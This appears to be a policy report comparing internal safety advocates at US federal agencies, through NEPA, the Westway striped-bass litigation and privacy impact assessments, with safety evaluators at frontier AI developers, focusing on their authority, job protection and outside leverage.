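# Public Agencies and Private AI Developers as Employers of Internal Safety Advocates

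## What gave agency analysts influence, and who does safety work at AI developers

An internal safety advocate is an employee assigned to assess the harm their employer's projects could cause and to argue for changing or stopping those projects. Examples include a biologist who reviews dam plans for the US Army Corps of Engineers and a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic who tests whether a new AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. The position is awkward because the employer usually wants the project to go ahead and can overrule the advocate.

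US federal agencies have employed internal safety advocates in large numbers since 1970, when the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) took effect, and some of them gained real influence over what their agencies built. A common explanation is that they had outside leverage, meaning that a court, a regulator, an auditor, a legislature or the public could create problems for an agency that overruled them. AI companies now employ people in a similar role, mostly without that backing. Whether the agencies' experience offers lessons about the companies depends on how the agency analysts gained their influence.

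### What NEPA requires

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in late 1969, imposes an assessment duty on every federal agency. The agency must study and write down the likely harms of an action before taking it. Section 101 commits the government to "use all practicable means and measures" to protect the environment, but this is hard to enforce. Section 102 contains the enforceable requirements, which Senator Henry Jackson, the Act's main sponsor, described as "action-forcing". The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, quoted that phrase with approval in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), its first full reading of the Act.

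Under Section 102 an agency must plan with a "systematic, interdisciplinary approach", so engineers cannot decide alone on a project that will affect a river or the air. Before any major action that would significantly affect the environment, the agency must prepare a "detailed statement", now generally called an environmental impact statement. It covers the expected harm, how much of that harm is unavoidable, and the alternatives, which the D.C. Circuit took to include dropping the project. The responsible official must also ask for comments from other agencies with legal authority or special expertise in the matter. The agency then makes the statement and comments public and keeps them with the proposal throughout its own review. Congress has since narrowed what the statement must cover to "reasonably foreseeable" effects and a reasonable range of feasible alternatives (Robert Glicksman,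 *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, 2025).

The Act does not require an agency to pick the least harmful option. An agency that has honestly studied a dam and published the results may still build it. Most government actions go through a quicker review than a full statement, or none at all. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?*, a 2025 blog post, relays the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen's point that agencies have a strong incentive to design projects that stay below the threshold for a full statement. Sometimes this makes a project less harmful, but it can also lead an agency to give up useful work, such as thinning a forest to reduce the risk of fire, because the work would trigger a statement.

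### How Calvert Cliffs put courts behind the duty

The Act named nobody to enforce it. Bamberger and Mulligan, in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), infer that the drafters expected agencies to carry it out on their own. But many agencies resisted, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear power plants, was among the more stubborn. Before NEPA, the Commission had maintained that it had no authority to consider environmental harm. After NEPA passed, it took eleven months to adopt rules under the Act, and according to Resources' *Calvert Cliffs* (1971), it evaluated only radiation until shortly before the ruling.

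Opponents of two reactors under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay, joined with the Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation to challenge four of the Commission's rules in court. *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) describes the rules in detail. The Commission's staff had to write an environmental statement, but the board that held the licensing hearing would not consider it unless someone at the hearing raised an environmental issue. Nobody could raise environmental issues other than radiation in proceedings that the Commission had announced before March 1971, fourteen months after the Act took effect. If another agency certified that a plant met that agency's environmental standards, such as those for water quality, the Commission accepted the certificate as conclusive. Where construction had already begun, the Commission would not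 order design changes until the plant was ready for an operating licence, when hardly any change would be worth its cost.

The court rejected all four rules in July 1971. The judges said of the first that Congress had meant the Act "to do more than regulate the flow of papers" in the bureaucracy, and of the delay that even an orderly transition must move "at a pace faster than a funeral procession". Their general holding, which remained important after the dispute over nuclear plants, was that Section 102 creates "judicially enforceable duties" and that an agency cannot escape them by pleading inconvenience, delay or expense. A court would probably not overturn a decision on its merits unless the agency had struck an arbitrary balance or clearly given the environment too little weight. But the court had to reverse if the agency had not weighed the environmental factors of the particular case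 fully and in good faith.

This changed a good deal for environmental staff inside an agency. Under the Commission's rules, they could write whatever they liked, but the decision-makers didn't have to read it. The D.C. Circuit held that the Act binds whole agencies, not only their professional staffs, so the hearing board had to examine the statement and weigh its contents for itself. The court also doubted that an outsider with enough knowledge, stamina and money would contest every bad staff recommendation, and it put the primary responsibility on the Commission.

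How much of this strictness came from Congress is debatable. On water quality, the Act's sponsor had told the Senate that a certificate from the proper agency would excuse the licensing agency from writing its own detailed statement. The court called the legislative history meagre and interpreted the text to mean the opposite. *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* welcomes the ruling but concedes that the Commission's reading was also reasonable. Five years later, in a passage that Bamberger and Mulligan quote, Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that judges had built a "common law" of NEPA and that this was the source of its success.

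### Judicial review and citizen suits

Judicial review is a court's examination of whether an agency's decision was lawful and adequately reasoned. NEPA has no clause that lets the public sue, so people who object to an impact statement use the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which allows a person harmed by a federal agency's final action to challenge it in federal court. The judge examines the administrative record, the documents the agency had when it made the decision, to determine whether the decision was arbitrary or capricious. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* describes this as a deferential test of whether the agency acted reasonably. A staff biologist's report that contradicts the final statement may well be in that record, although agencies often withhold their internal deliberations.

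If the agency loses, the court usually sends the decision back for more work and can stop construction in the meantime. The agency may then reach the same result with a better statement. Still, managers know that a halted project loses money every month.

A citizen suit is a lawsuit that members of the public can bring to enforce a statute that allows such suits. The Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act all do. Under the Clean Water Act, someone who uses a river can sue a factory for illegally discharging into it, without needing an agency decision first, and the court can impose penalties. Lawyers use the broader term "private right of action" for any legal right of a private person to sue over a violation.

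The Administrative Procedure Act applies only to federal agencies. So if Congress copied NEPA's text and applied it to private AI developers, they would have to write statements, but no one could challenge a bad one unless the new law also created a right to sue or gave a regulator the power to enforce it.

### Serge Taylor's explanation, and the people who doubted it

Courts see only a small share of agency decisions, but the political scientist Serge Taylor offered an explanation for why the possibility of a lawsuit would affect the rest. *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) examines how the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service operated under NEPA.

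The argument starts with hiring, because an agency that has to analyse effects on fish needs people who know about fish, and in 1970 an agency that built dams employed mostly civil engineers. Legal Planet, which cites Taylor's book on this point, adds that a fisheries scientist is likely to care about fish as well as know about them. The duty to analyse effects therefore changes who takes part in planning, even in agencies whose leaders regard the analysis as a nuisance.

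New staff could easily end up writing reports that nobody reads, but according to Taylor, outside readers prevent this. Other agencies comment on the draft, and environmental groups with their own scientists can too. When a manager wants a rosier estimate, a specialist can truthfully reply that a competent critic will spot the error, so the manager has to take the reply seriously.

Criticism alone does an agency little harm, but a credible threat of a lawsuit can delay a project. A manager who wants to start building on schedule therefore has a reason to fix the project's weak points before a judge sees them, and the agency's in-house specialist can identify them. The two bargain, and the agency moves a road, shrinks a reservoir, or pays for new habitat. Because nobody sues, there is no court record of these changes, which makes this kind of influence hard to count.

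The last step, which matters most for private employers, is that the specialists' standing inside the agency depends on the outsiders. If the environmental groups run out of money, or the courts lose interest, the manager can go back to ignoring the biologist. The outsiders also depend on the specialists, because they learn what to object to from the published analysis. Bamberger and Mulligan borrow Taylor's list of what makes an environmental unit effective, only some of which the unit controls: its own commitment to the task, its autonomy, outside support and clear goals.

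Many early observers of NEPA expected much less of it. Joseph Sax, a leading environmental lawyer, predicted in 1973 that laws of this kind would produce "little except fodder for law review writers" and contracts for environmental consultants. Others complained that agencies wrote their statements after making the basic decisions. *NEPA in Practice* (1976) traces part of the trouble to the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the Act. Its guidelines dealt only with how to prepare statements, and they did not explicitly remind agencies until 1973 that a statement was a means to the Act's policy goals. The article also argues that vigorous judicial review, for all its benefits, reinforced the agencies' attention to procedure.

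*Debate within and debate without*, a study from the University of California, Berkeley, raises a different objection. It examines how NEPA changed the reading of the Mineral Leasing Act, and it credits the progress there to a change in the premises behind decisions, giving little credit to the writing and reviewing of environmental impact statements. It also argues that the range of views inside agencies can fully reflect the views outside, which would make outside confrontation less necessary than Taylor thought.

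Sax was right about the consultants, who now write a great many impact statements, but later evidence mostly supports Taylor on the larger point. Bamberger and Mulligan report that agency employees themselves attribute the change in their agencies to increasingly detailed guidelines from the Council on Environmental Quality and to courts willing to issue costly injunctions, forms of oversight that the Act had not provided for. In *A Study of Its Effectiveness After Twenty-five Years* (1997), the Council called NEPA a success that had made agencies take a "hard look" at consequences, though it was partly evaluating its own work. The Berkeley objection is harder to dismiss, but at least some of the insiders with unorthodox views probably had their jobs because of the duty, so inside and outside causes are difficult to separate. Agencies also responded very differently to the same statute, which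 suggests that a legal duty alone does not determine the outcome.

Taylor was describing agencies that faced demanding judges. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about an 88-mile railway for Utah crude oil, the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on how much detail an environmental impact statement contains and which effects it covers. The Court added, in a passage that Glicksman criticises, that a project need not lose its approval even if its statement is defective. This leaves managers with less reason to bargain than in Taylor's day.

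### Safety work at a frontier developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law that uses the term sets its own threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Each has published a safety framework that explains how the company assesses severe risks and what it does when a model reaches set danger levels. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

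Evaluation teams do much of the daily safety work. They receive a near-final version of a model and try to find out what it can do if misused or acting on its own. They may have it attack a practice computer network, or measure whether people with little training in biology get further on a laboratory problem with its help than without. Other staff, known as red-teamers, look for ways around the model's safeguards. The testing window, which runs from when the near-final model arrives to when it is released, is usually far shorter than an environmental review.

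Evaluators report their results to people who did not run the tests. Neither OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, nor the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy gave evaluators a veto. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the findings and recommends whether the safeguards suffice. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Under Anthropic's policy, staff reported on the model's abilities and the company's safeguards, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision.

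The company publishes a system card alongside the model, reporting on its tests and known risks. System cards are the industry's closest equivalent to impact statements, and some are long and frank. But an agency must circulate a draft impact statement while the decision is still open, and other agencies' comments become part of the record. A system card normally appears on the day of release, after the company has made its decision. The company also chooses most of the card's contents. Frameworks and system cards began as voluntary practices, and legislators have only recently begun to require parts of them.

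Many researchers at these companies with "safety" in their job titles study how to make models behave as intended, which is closer to ordinary engineering than to internal safety advocacy. The evaluators and the members of an advisory group fit the description of internal safety advocates better, since their findings can count against a release.

Their terms of employment differ from those of a government biologist. A career federal employee has civil service tenure, which means the government may remove them only for stated cause, ordinarily with thirty days' written notice, a chance to answer, and an appeal to an independent board. Tenure does not stop a manager from moving an inconvenient specialist to other duties. Most private employees in the United States work at will, meaning either side may end the employment at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. The law often forbids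 retaliation against someone who reports a crime, but a safety researcher who argues that a legal release is a bad idea has not reported one. Staff at AI developers also sign confidentiality terms, and much of their pay is equity, a stake in the company that gains value as the company does.

### Five conditions for comparing employers

The same questions about authority and job protection apply to the people a dam-building agency and an AI company employ to find harm, although the two organisations have little else in common. Authority is the advocate's formal power over a decision, which can range from approval that a project needs before it proceeds to advice that a manager may set aside. Job protection concerns what the employer can do to an advocate who persists, including dismissal and subtler penalties.

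A warning leaves a visible record when it is in writing and people outside the organisation can obtain it. Without that record, a court or a journalist has nothing to compare with the official account. An assessment has enough time when it begins early enough, and lasts long enough, to change the project. The Atomic Energy Commission's plan to postpone design changes until a reactor was complete would have failed the time condition, however good the staff's analysis was.

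The remaining condition is an outsider who can act. For the analysts in Taylor's study, this was usually an environmental group with a lawyer. A reader alarmed by a system card may still have no right to sue, no power to order a delay, and no way to see the test results that the company left out.

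## Westway, 1971–1985: fish biologists, a public record and a federal court

Westway was a plan to replace the crumbling elevated highway on Manhattan's west side with a six-lane interstate from the Battery to 42nd Street, most of it in a tunnel. The tunnel would run through new land made by filling 242 acres of the Hudson River, and the city would gain a 93-acre park and about 100 acres for housing and businesses. By 1984 the estimated cost was about $2 billion, of which the federal government would pay 90 per cent. The governor, the mayor and the federal highway agency all backed it. New York abandoned the project in 1985, after federal officials failed to explain to a court why they had changed their account of the harm it would do to young striped bass.

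### A "biological wasteland"

Planning began in 1971, and the next year the state and the city set up the West Side Highway Project, an office staffed almost entirely by consultants. In May and June 1973 one of its consulting firms sampled the water between the disused piers, where the landfill would go, and found hardly any fish. The Project relied on those results in a draft impact statement in 1974. The National Marine Fisheries Service replied that the draft contained too little information to judge the harm, but the Project did no more sampling. In the final statement of January 1977, which the state transportation department and the Federal Highway Administration signed, the Project described the basins between the piers as "biologically impoverished". An attached technical report used the phrase "biological wasteland".

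Thomas Griesa, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, later heard the lawsuits over Westway. Griesa (1982), in *Action for Rational Transit v. West Side Highway Project*, noted that the technical report contradicted itself, since it also described a full food chain in the basins, from bacteria up to fish. The firm had used minnow traps, which are unsuitable for measuring how many fish live in a place. Employees of the Project and the highway agency testified that they knew, even before they had better data, that the timing and technique of the 1973 sampling were faulty, according to Kearse (1983) in *Sierra Club Nyc v. United States Army Corps of Engineers*, an appeals court ruling on the case.

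The landfill also needed a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which the state applied for in April 1977. Three federal agencies objected: the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Fisheries Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service. The Corps's own regulations required it to give "great weight" to the views of the two wildlife agencies. Its district engineer instead forwarded all the objections to the Project, which replied with several hundred pages and dismissed the EPA's opinion as "meaningless".

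The EPA persuaded the state to do a proper survey. From April 1979 to April 1980 the engineering firm Lawler, Matusky & Skelly towed nets through the basins and the open river, and it found 22 species of fish in an area that was supposed to be a wasteland. In January 1980 the catch at one of the two sites among the piers was 610 striped bass per ten-minute tow. Between October and March, striped bass in the basins outnumbered those at the river sites by at least 15 to 1, and in one month by 105 to 1. More than 90 per cent of them were in their first two years. The firm also sampled other places from the Lower Bay to Haverstraw Bay, and only the New Jersey shore directly opposite had nearly as many. Young bass were evidently sheltering in the basins for the winter, and the Hudson is the second-largest source of striped bass for the Atlantic coast, after Chesapeake Bay.

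The Corps's district engineer recommended the permit in September 1979 without waiting for the survey. His superiors at the division office waited, and asked the Project for the data in early 1980. The Project refused, saying the Corps might have to release the figures under the Freedom of Information Act. In June it sent a progress report that stopped at November 1979 and so left out most of the winter. The Corps received the main volume in September 1980. Its chief approved the permit five months later, and the Corps issued it on 13 March 1981.

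### The first injunction

The Sierra Club and other groups sued that month. Their lawyers had obtained some of the interim survey data the previous summer and had already argued to the Corps that the data required a new impact statement.

Griesa dismissed most of the case before trial, including the claims about traffic, air quality, flooding and alternatives to the highway. The fish claim went to trial in January 1982. None of the officers who had decided on the permit testified. The only witness from the district office was a junior biologist, Linda Monte, who had drafted its findings on aquatic life. Griesa inferred that her conclusions reflected positions her superiors had already taken. On 31 March he set the permit aside and stopped the landfill until the Corps complied with NEPA and the Clean Water Act. After a second trial that spring he ruled against the highway agency too, finding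 that it had colluded with the state to persuade the Corps not to write its own impact statement.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld most of Griesa's decision in February 1983. Kearse reversed a ruling under the Rivers and Harbors Act, because private persons cannot sue under the relevant section, and struck down Griesa's appointment of a special master to supervise the agencies. But she kept an order that the Corps and the highway agency record all their "activities, deliberations, and communications" while they reconsidered Westway. Courts normally let agencies decide how to build a record, but the trials here had revealed lost files, witnesses who could not remember events, and an engineer who was "absolutely certain" that he had written a passage until a document showed that the state had supplied the wording.

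### From "significant" to "minor"

The state applied again in April 1982, and the Corps had to decide how much more to study the fish. A workshop of outside experts recommended a 17-month study covering two winters. The district engineer, Colonel Walter Smith, decided against any study. The Justice Department then learned that he had been discussing a job with the state's main engineering contractor on the highway, and the Corps took him off the case.

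His successor, Colonel Fletcher Griffis, called a second workshop and chose the 17-month study. Governor Mario Cuomo asked the Secretary of the Army to take the decision away from Griffis. An Army task force estimated that the study would cost $9 million and that delaying Westway's benefits would cost another $60 million. In December 1983 Griffis's superiors limited the study to the rest of that winter, and three of the six members of his technical panel resigned. Griffis had acted as something like an internal safety advocate and lost. He later testified that he believed he was being ordered to write an impact statement without the minimum research it needed.

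In May 1984 the Corps published a draft supplemental statement based on the four-month study. Leonard Houston, the Corps's project biologist, wrote the statement and estimated that the site held 20 to 33 per cent of the young striped bass in the area studied. He said losing the site would be a "significant adverse impact" on the Hudson stock.

NEPA would have allowed the Corps to publish that finding and approve the landfill anyway, but the Clean Water Act would not. Under guidelines that the EPA had written with the Army, the Corps had to refuse any landfill that would contribute to "significant degradation" of the water, which included significantly adverse effects on fish habitat. Everyone in the later lawsuit accepted that Houston's finding, had it stood, would have required the Corps to deny the permit. No manager in the Corps could waive that requirement, which depended on a staff biologist's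 choice of adjective.

In the final statement, issued on 27 November 1984, the Corps downgraded the harm to "minor". It had collected no new field data since May. Its statisticians had finished analysing the existing data and raised their best estimate of the site's share of first-year bass to 44 per cent. The Corps rejected that figure and used 26 to 33 per cent, which was no lower than the range in the draft. On this basis Griffis approved the permit in January 1985, and the highway agency approved the money in March.

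### What the 1985 trial brought out

The trial ran for 30 days between May and July 1985. *Sierra Club v. US Army Corps of Engineers* (Griesa, 1985) gives an unusually close view of how an agency's assessment changes before publication. Griffis, Houston and the district's chief regulatory officer, Dennis Suszkowski, testified for eleven days in the opening stage alone, whereas a judge would ordinarily have read the administrative record and heard lawyers argue about it.

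The Corps had not kept the records the court had ordered. Griffis had told his staff in writing to log all contacts, inside and outside the Corps, but at trial he said that for internal meetings he had required only the date, the names and the topics. Some staff had destroyed their notes. All three witnesses maintained that the conclusion had never changed, and that by "significant" Houston had meant measurable but small.

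On the 24th day, the government announced that it had just handed over a set of working drafts. The plaintiffs had asked for them before the trial, during discovery, when each side must give the other its relevant documents. Suszkowski had found two of them at home, and the others had been in the US Attorney's office all along. The full sequence, including the two public versions, was as follows.

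| Version (1984) | How the Corps described the harm |
|---|---|
| Public draft, May | "significant adverse impact" |
| First working draft, undated | population declines, "significant and permanent" |
| Working draft, 25 September | essentially the same conclusions |
| Working draft, 19 October | "significant adverse effect", defined as declines perhaps hard to quantify |
| Working draft, 22 October | "significant impact", but "relatively inconsequential" to the stock |
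| Working draft, 16 November | "probable impact" |
| Final statement, 27 November | "minor" |

Houston returned to the witness stand the next day with a new explanation. He said he no longer believed that young bass used the piers as a staging area before leaving the river, and that this made the site less important. But he conceded that he had dropped the idea before he wrote the first working draft, and the first two working drafts still rated the harm at least as high as the public draft had. Something changed the assessment between 25 September and 19 October, and no meeting notes recorded what it was.

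In August, Suszkowski had given Griffis a draft decision refusing the permit, and Griffis later told him to write one granting it. Christopher Daggett, the EPA's regional administrator, drafted a letter attacking the unexplained switch. A staff member in Washington warned that "nothing will kill this project faster than this letter". The letter the EPA eventually sent still opposed the permit but left out that criticism.

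The Corps had relied heavily on one consultant, William Dovel, for the theory that the bass only passed through the area. Dovel's unpublished report described the site as a place where the bass spent the winter. He told the court that he had disagreed with that description when he wrote it.

Managers plainly overruled one biologist in the table, Suszkowski. It is less certain that they overruled Houston, who wrote every version himself and denied under oath that his conclusion had changed. The plaintiffs pointed to meetings between Griffis and senior Army officials in early October, but Griesa declined to find improper influence, because there was no direct evidence of it and, according to Griffis's log, nobody had discussed Westway's merits. Agencies publish drafts so that they can revise them, so a revision alone proves little. This one was damaging because Griesa looked for a legitimate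 reason for it, such as new data, lower estimates or a mistake in the earlier reasoning, and found none.

### The appeal and the end of Westway

In August 1985 Griesa voided the permit and the funding and permanently banned the project. On 11 September the Second Circuit, in *Sierra Club Nyc v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (Cardamone, 1985), agreed that the permit was void because the Corps had not explained its change of position, and called the Corps's definition of "significant" Orwellian. But the court lifted the permanent ban, since judges may not stop an agency from trying again. It also held that Griesa should not have weighed rival experts against each other or second-guessed the length of the fish study.

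The Corps could therefore have written a third statement. Two of the three judges thought it might find an honest explanation for the change by re-examining the existing data. The other judge, Walter Mansfield, thought this "well nigh impossible" without more research. New York had no time to find out, because its right to exchange the interstate money for other transport funds was due to expire on 30 September. The state and city dropped Westway that month and moved much of the money to mass transit. They later built an ordinary boulevard and a park along the river.

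### How much outsiders can usually see

Few challengers get to see an agency's working drafts. The Freedom of Information Act exempts memoranda within and between agencies that a party suing the agency could not obtain. Courts read this exemption to cover deliberative material, such as opinions and recommendations that staff give before a decision. Agencies must generally still release facts that they can separate from the advice, and since 2016 the protection for deliberations has lapsed after 25 years. The exemption exists because staff will write more candidly if they don't expect their memos to become public. That may help an internal safety advocate to be blunt, but it also lets a manager overrule the advocate without anyone outside knowing.

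The Supreme Court applied the exemption to fairly similar facts in *United States Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021). Biologists at the two federal wildlife agencies had drafted opinions that a proposed EPA rule on power-plant cooling water would jeopardize protected species. Their superiors never adopted the drafts, the EPA revised the rule, and the agencies then found that the revised rule would not jeopardize the species. The Court held that the agencies could withhold the drafts.

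Suing doesn't necessarily get around this. The agency compiles its own administrative record and normally leaves out internal drafts. The D.C. Circuit held in 2019 that deliberative documents are not part of the record, and a challenger usually needs strong evidence of bad faith to obtain them. In the Westway appeal, Cardamone suggested that Griesa had been drawn too far into the Corps's "privileged internal processes". He excused the long trial partly because the Corps had disobeyed the record-keeping order that the earlier misconduct had prompted.

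The working drafts may have mattered less than their late and dramatic arrival suggests. The appeals court thought Griesa could have reached the same result without most of the trial, because the public draft and the final statement contradicted each other and the Corps had given no reason. It added that the judges might have accepted the final version if the Corps had published it first. On that view, the decisive disclosure came from NEPA's routine requirement that agencies publish a draft while the decision is still open. One drawback is that an agency's lawyers can respond by vetting the wording of public drafts more carefully.

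### The biologists without the plaintiffs

By early 1981 the federal biologists had been objecting for nearly four years, and their main achievement was the survey. It proved them right, but the Corps approved the permit. The three agencies could have appealed to the Assistant Secretary of the Army but chose not to. The Fisheries Service explained that it lacked a "firm conviction" that the damage would be severe and irreversible. The EPA could have vetoed the landfill but did not. If nobody had sued, the state would have had its permit. The Corps and the highway agency had begun to discuss compensation for the lost habitat, and the biologists might have won some.

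The plaintiffs needed the biologists just as much, because their complaints about traffic and air quality failed before trial, while a year of trawling data and written objections from three federal agencies supported the fish claim. This resembles the mutual dependence Taylor described, although most of the persistent objectors worked for other agencies, where the Corps could not reassign them. The Corps's own biologists, Monte and Houston, drafted the conclusions that their superiors signed and then relied on to approve the permit.

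Some people thought the city lost a good project. Mansfield wrote that Westway "may well be in the public interest", and Cardamone acknowledged that many would mourn its benefits, which included the park and 7,100 homes. But Griffis testified that the city did not need Westway for transport, and the state conceded that this was true of the lower West Side. Improving the existing road would have cost about $50 million. The case for spending another $1.95 billion therefore rested on parkland and property development, and the highway agency had no authority to pay for a development project.

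The courts did not decide whether Westway was worth building. Kearse expressly took no view, and wrote that the highway agency could lawfully have decided in 1977 that the benefits outweighed the harm to fish. The permit rules were also looser then, because the existence of a practical alternative was only one factor for the Corps to consider until 1980, when it became a ground for refusal. An honest impact statement in 1977 would have given Westway a better chance than it had at any later time, and Mansfield blamed the Corps for the roadblock.

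## Privacy officers at Homeland Security and the State Department under one law

In the E-Government Act of 2002, Congress applied the idea behind NEPA to personal data. Section 208 requires a federal agency to write a privacy impact assessment before it builds or buys a computer system that handles information about identifiable people. This requirement gave privacy staff something to work with, but they had little of the outside leverage that the Westway biologists had. By 2008 nobody had challenged an assessment in court, according to Bamberger and Mulligan, two Berkeley law professors who studied how agencies complied. They found that two departments considering the same technology under the same law produced very different assessments.

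### What the Act requires

An assessment must state what information the agency will collect and why, how it will use and secure it, who else will receive it, and what notice or chance to consent people will get. The full list is in *Privacy Impact Assessments* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that has sued repeatedly over the assessment requirement. The agency's chief information officer or an equivalent official reviews the assessment, and the agency then publishes it.

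The White House Office of Management and Budget asked for more in its 2003 guidance. Agencies must identify threats to privacy, discuss alternatives and ways to reduce the risks, justify the final design, and say which choices they made because of the assessment. They also submit assessments with their budget requests, so in principle the office could delay funding for a badly assessed project.

Compliance was uneven in 2006, according to agencies' own figures. Across the government, 16 per cent of the systems that needed an assessment lacked a complete or current one, compared with 76 per cent at the Department of Homeland Security. The State Department reported that it had assessed 151 per cent of its systems, a figure that Bamberger and Mulligan attribute to a difference in terminology.

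### Two plans for radio chips

Besides these totals, Bamberger and Mulligan examined two decisions about radio-frequency identification, in which a reader picks up data from a small chip without touching it. They worked mainly from published documents and records the government had released on request. They also interviewed Nuala O'Connor Kelly, Homeland Security's first chief privacy officer, and Peter Swire, the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy.

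The State Department wanted a chip in US passports that would hold the details printed on the data page and a digital copy of the photograph. The chip would make passports harder to forge, but a stranger with a reader might "skim" the data from a traveller's pocket. An attacker looking for Americans would need only the traveller's nationality.

State Department staff were discussing skimming by January 2003. Yet the assessment they completed in 2004 was seven paragraphs long and did not mention radio chips, their risks or any alternative. The department asked for tests of the passport's vulnerability only in February 2005, the month it published its proposed rule. In that rule it declined to encrypt the data, saying that the chip held only what was already visible on the page.

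After critics attacked the plan, the department added a cover material that blocks skimming, a code that restricts access to authorised readers, and encryption of the transmission. These were substantial improvements, but they came with a one-year delay to the launch. The department's assessment had given the critics almost no useful information, and the department never examined whether a chip that works at a distance was the right choice.

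Homeland Security considered similar chips for US-VISIT, its system for recording the arrival and departure of foreign visitors. The department planned to put a chip in the paper form visitors carried, so that electronic readers at land borders could register their departure. The chip would hold only a serial number, and the personal data would stay in the department's database.

The Department of Homeland Security published two assessments of US-VISIT in 2004, one eight pages long and the other thirty-three. They described the system's design and data flows and listed the threats and remedies in charts. Under the budget office's guidance, the department did not have to assess a system about foreigners, but Senator Joseph Lieberman, the author of the E-Government Act, accused it in December 2003 of violating the Act by not assessing the programme's biometric technology.

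Kelly also met with privacy and immigration groups, which wanted to know how visitors could correct mistakes in their records and how long the department would keep the data. Bamberger and Mulligan report that later assessments and the final design reflected points from these meetings. But the department finished its feasibility study of the radio tags only in January 2005, so neither of the 2004 assessments could have included the results.

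Homeland Security dropped the tags in 2007 because they could not confirm that the person leaving the country was the one who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the assessments and the scrutiny that came with them made this decision much easier. That is plausible but hard to check, since the official reason was that the technology did not work.

### Why Homeland Security did better

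The law that created Homeland Security also created its privacy officer, the first statutory privacy officer in a federal agency. The officer had to ensure that new technology did not erode privacy protections, conduct assessments, and report to Congress each year. Tom Ridge, the first secretary, chose Kelly, who had held a similar job at the Commerce Department and had earlier worked for the technology company DoubleClick. She reported directly to Ridge and was part of his senior leadership team.

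The statute was ambiguous about whether Kelly's reports had to go through the secretary first. Kelly, with Ridge's support, maintained that neither the secretary nor the budget office should review them. The annual report did go through a review, but she kept the department and the White House from editing her office's assessments and other reports. She also looked for chances to speak to Congress and the press, even when the news reflected badly on the department. She could then use the prospect of outside attention as a threat inside the department. Taylor described a similar mechanism under NEPA, with a plaintiff in place of Congress and the press.

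The State Department's senior privacy official was its assistant secretary for administration, who had many other duties, and the post was vacant for more than a year after May 2005. Career civil servants did the daily work. Some had long experience with privacy, but none had Kelly's rank. Officials designated under this arrangement reported on privacy to their own agency's inspector general, which gave them no independent way to report to Congress.

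Kelly's staff included lawyers and technologists, several of whom had worked on privacy at the Federal Trade Commission or in the private sector. Privacy offices in other agencies had grown out of units that handled records requests and compliance with the Privacy Act of 1974. Kelly also placed privacy officers in the operating divisions, and US-VISIT had its own. A specialist who works alongside the engineers can object while they are still choosing a design.

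Ridge also agreed to Kelly's request for an outside advisory committee of privacy and security experts, nearly all from companies and universities. It met quarterly, set its own agenda, and questioned officials about particular projects. Bamberger and Mulligan cite psychological research which found that people anticipate more counterarguments when they must explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. But the department announced the first members in February 2005, so the committee could have influenced later work, including the scrutiny of the tags, but not the quality of the 2004 assessments.

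### Drafts that outsiders could not read

Neither department had to consult the public on a draft assessment. In the Westway case, the unexplained difference between the public draft and the final statement was enough to void the permit. Under the E-Government Act, outsiders might see only the finished assessment, sometimes after the agency has bought the system. The budget office made this worse by encouraging agencies to settle their budgets before publishing assessments.

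In August 2003, EPIC filed a Freedom of Information Act request with the Transportation Security Administration, part of Homeland Security, for its assessments of CAPPS II, a planned system for identifying terrorists among airline passengers. According to the U.S. District Court in Washington, the agency found four drafts, the earliest from November 2002 and the last two dated a day apart in July 2003. It withheld all four on the grounds that they were part of its deliberations.

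EPIC sued, and in August 2004 a judge ordered the agency to explain which portions of a draft were exempt from disclosure, according to Government Executive's *Judge requires disclosure of passenger-screening report* (2004). The government had shelved CAPPS II by then, but the court still rejected EPIC's request in *EPIC v. TSA* (2006) because the drafts were "predecisional". Homeland Security, which did better on radio chips, had also fought to keep its drafts secret.

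Outsiders also struggled with the technology. To understand the passport chip, they had to work through standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization, some mandatory and some optional, without knowing exactly which ones the State Department would use. Ideally they would have tested the chip themselves. Neither department commissioned systematic research into how the chips would affect privacy. An agency that buys a system without making a formal rule does not have to invite public comment.

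The White House budget office could have made up for some of this. Under Clinton, Swire had worked there as a political appointee with good access to senior officials. The Bush administration did not keep the post and left privacy to a policy analyst with little authority to challenge an agency. Agencies were supposed to start writing assessments in April 2003, but the budget office did not issue its guidance until September. Congress also paid little attention to the assessments, and Bamberger and Mulligan found only two hearings that discussed them at any length.

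### How far a comparison of two agencies goes

The two departments worked under the same statute and guidance, so the wording of the duty cannot explain the difference between them. The actual cause is much harder to identify because several factors were present at once. Homeland Security had a senior privacy officer, expert staff and a sympathetic secretary, and it was so new that its routines were still forming. The projects also differed, as the State Department was working to an international standard and chose to put personal details on the chip itself.

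The evidence is also limited, because Bamberger and Mulligan relied partly on Kelly's account of her own success and named no interviewee from the State Department. US-VISIT may have been an unusually good case even for Homeland Security, because many of the department's systems lacked a proper privacy assessment. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the department had developed a data-mining tool without assessing its privacy risks.

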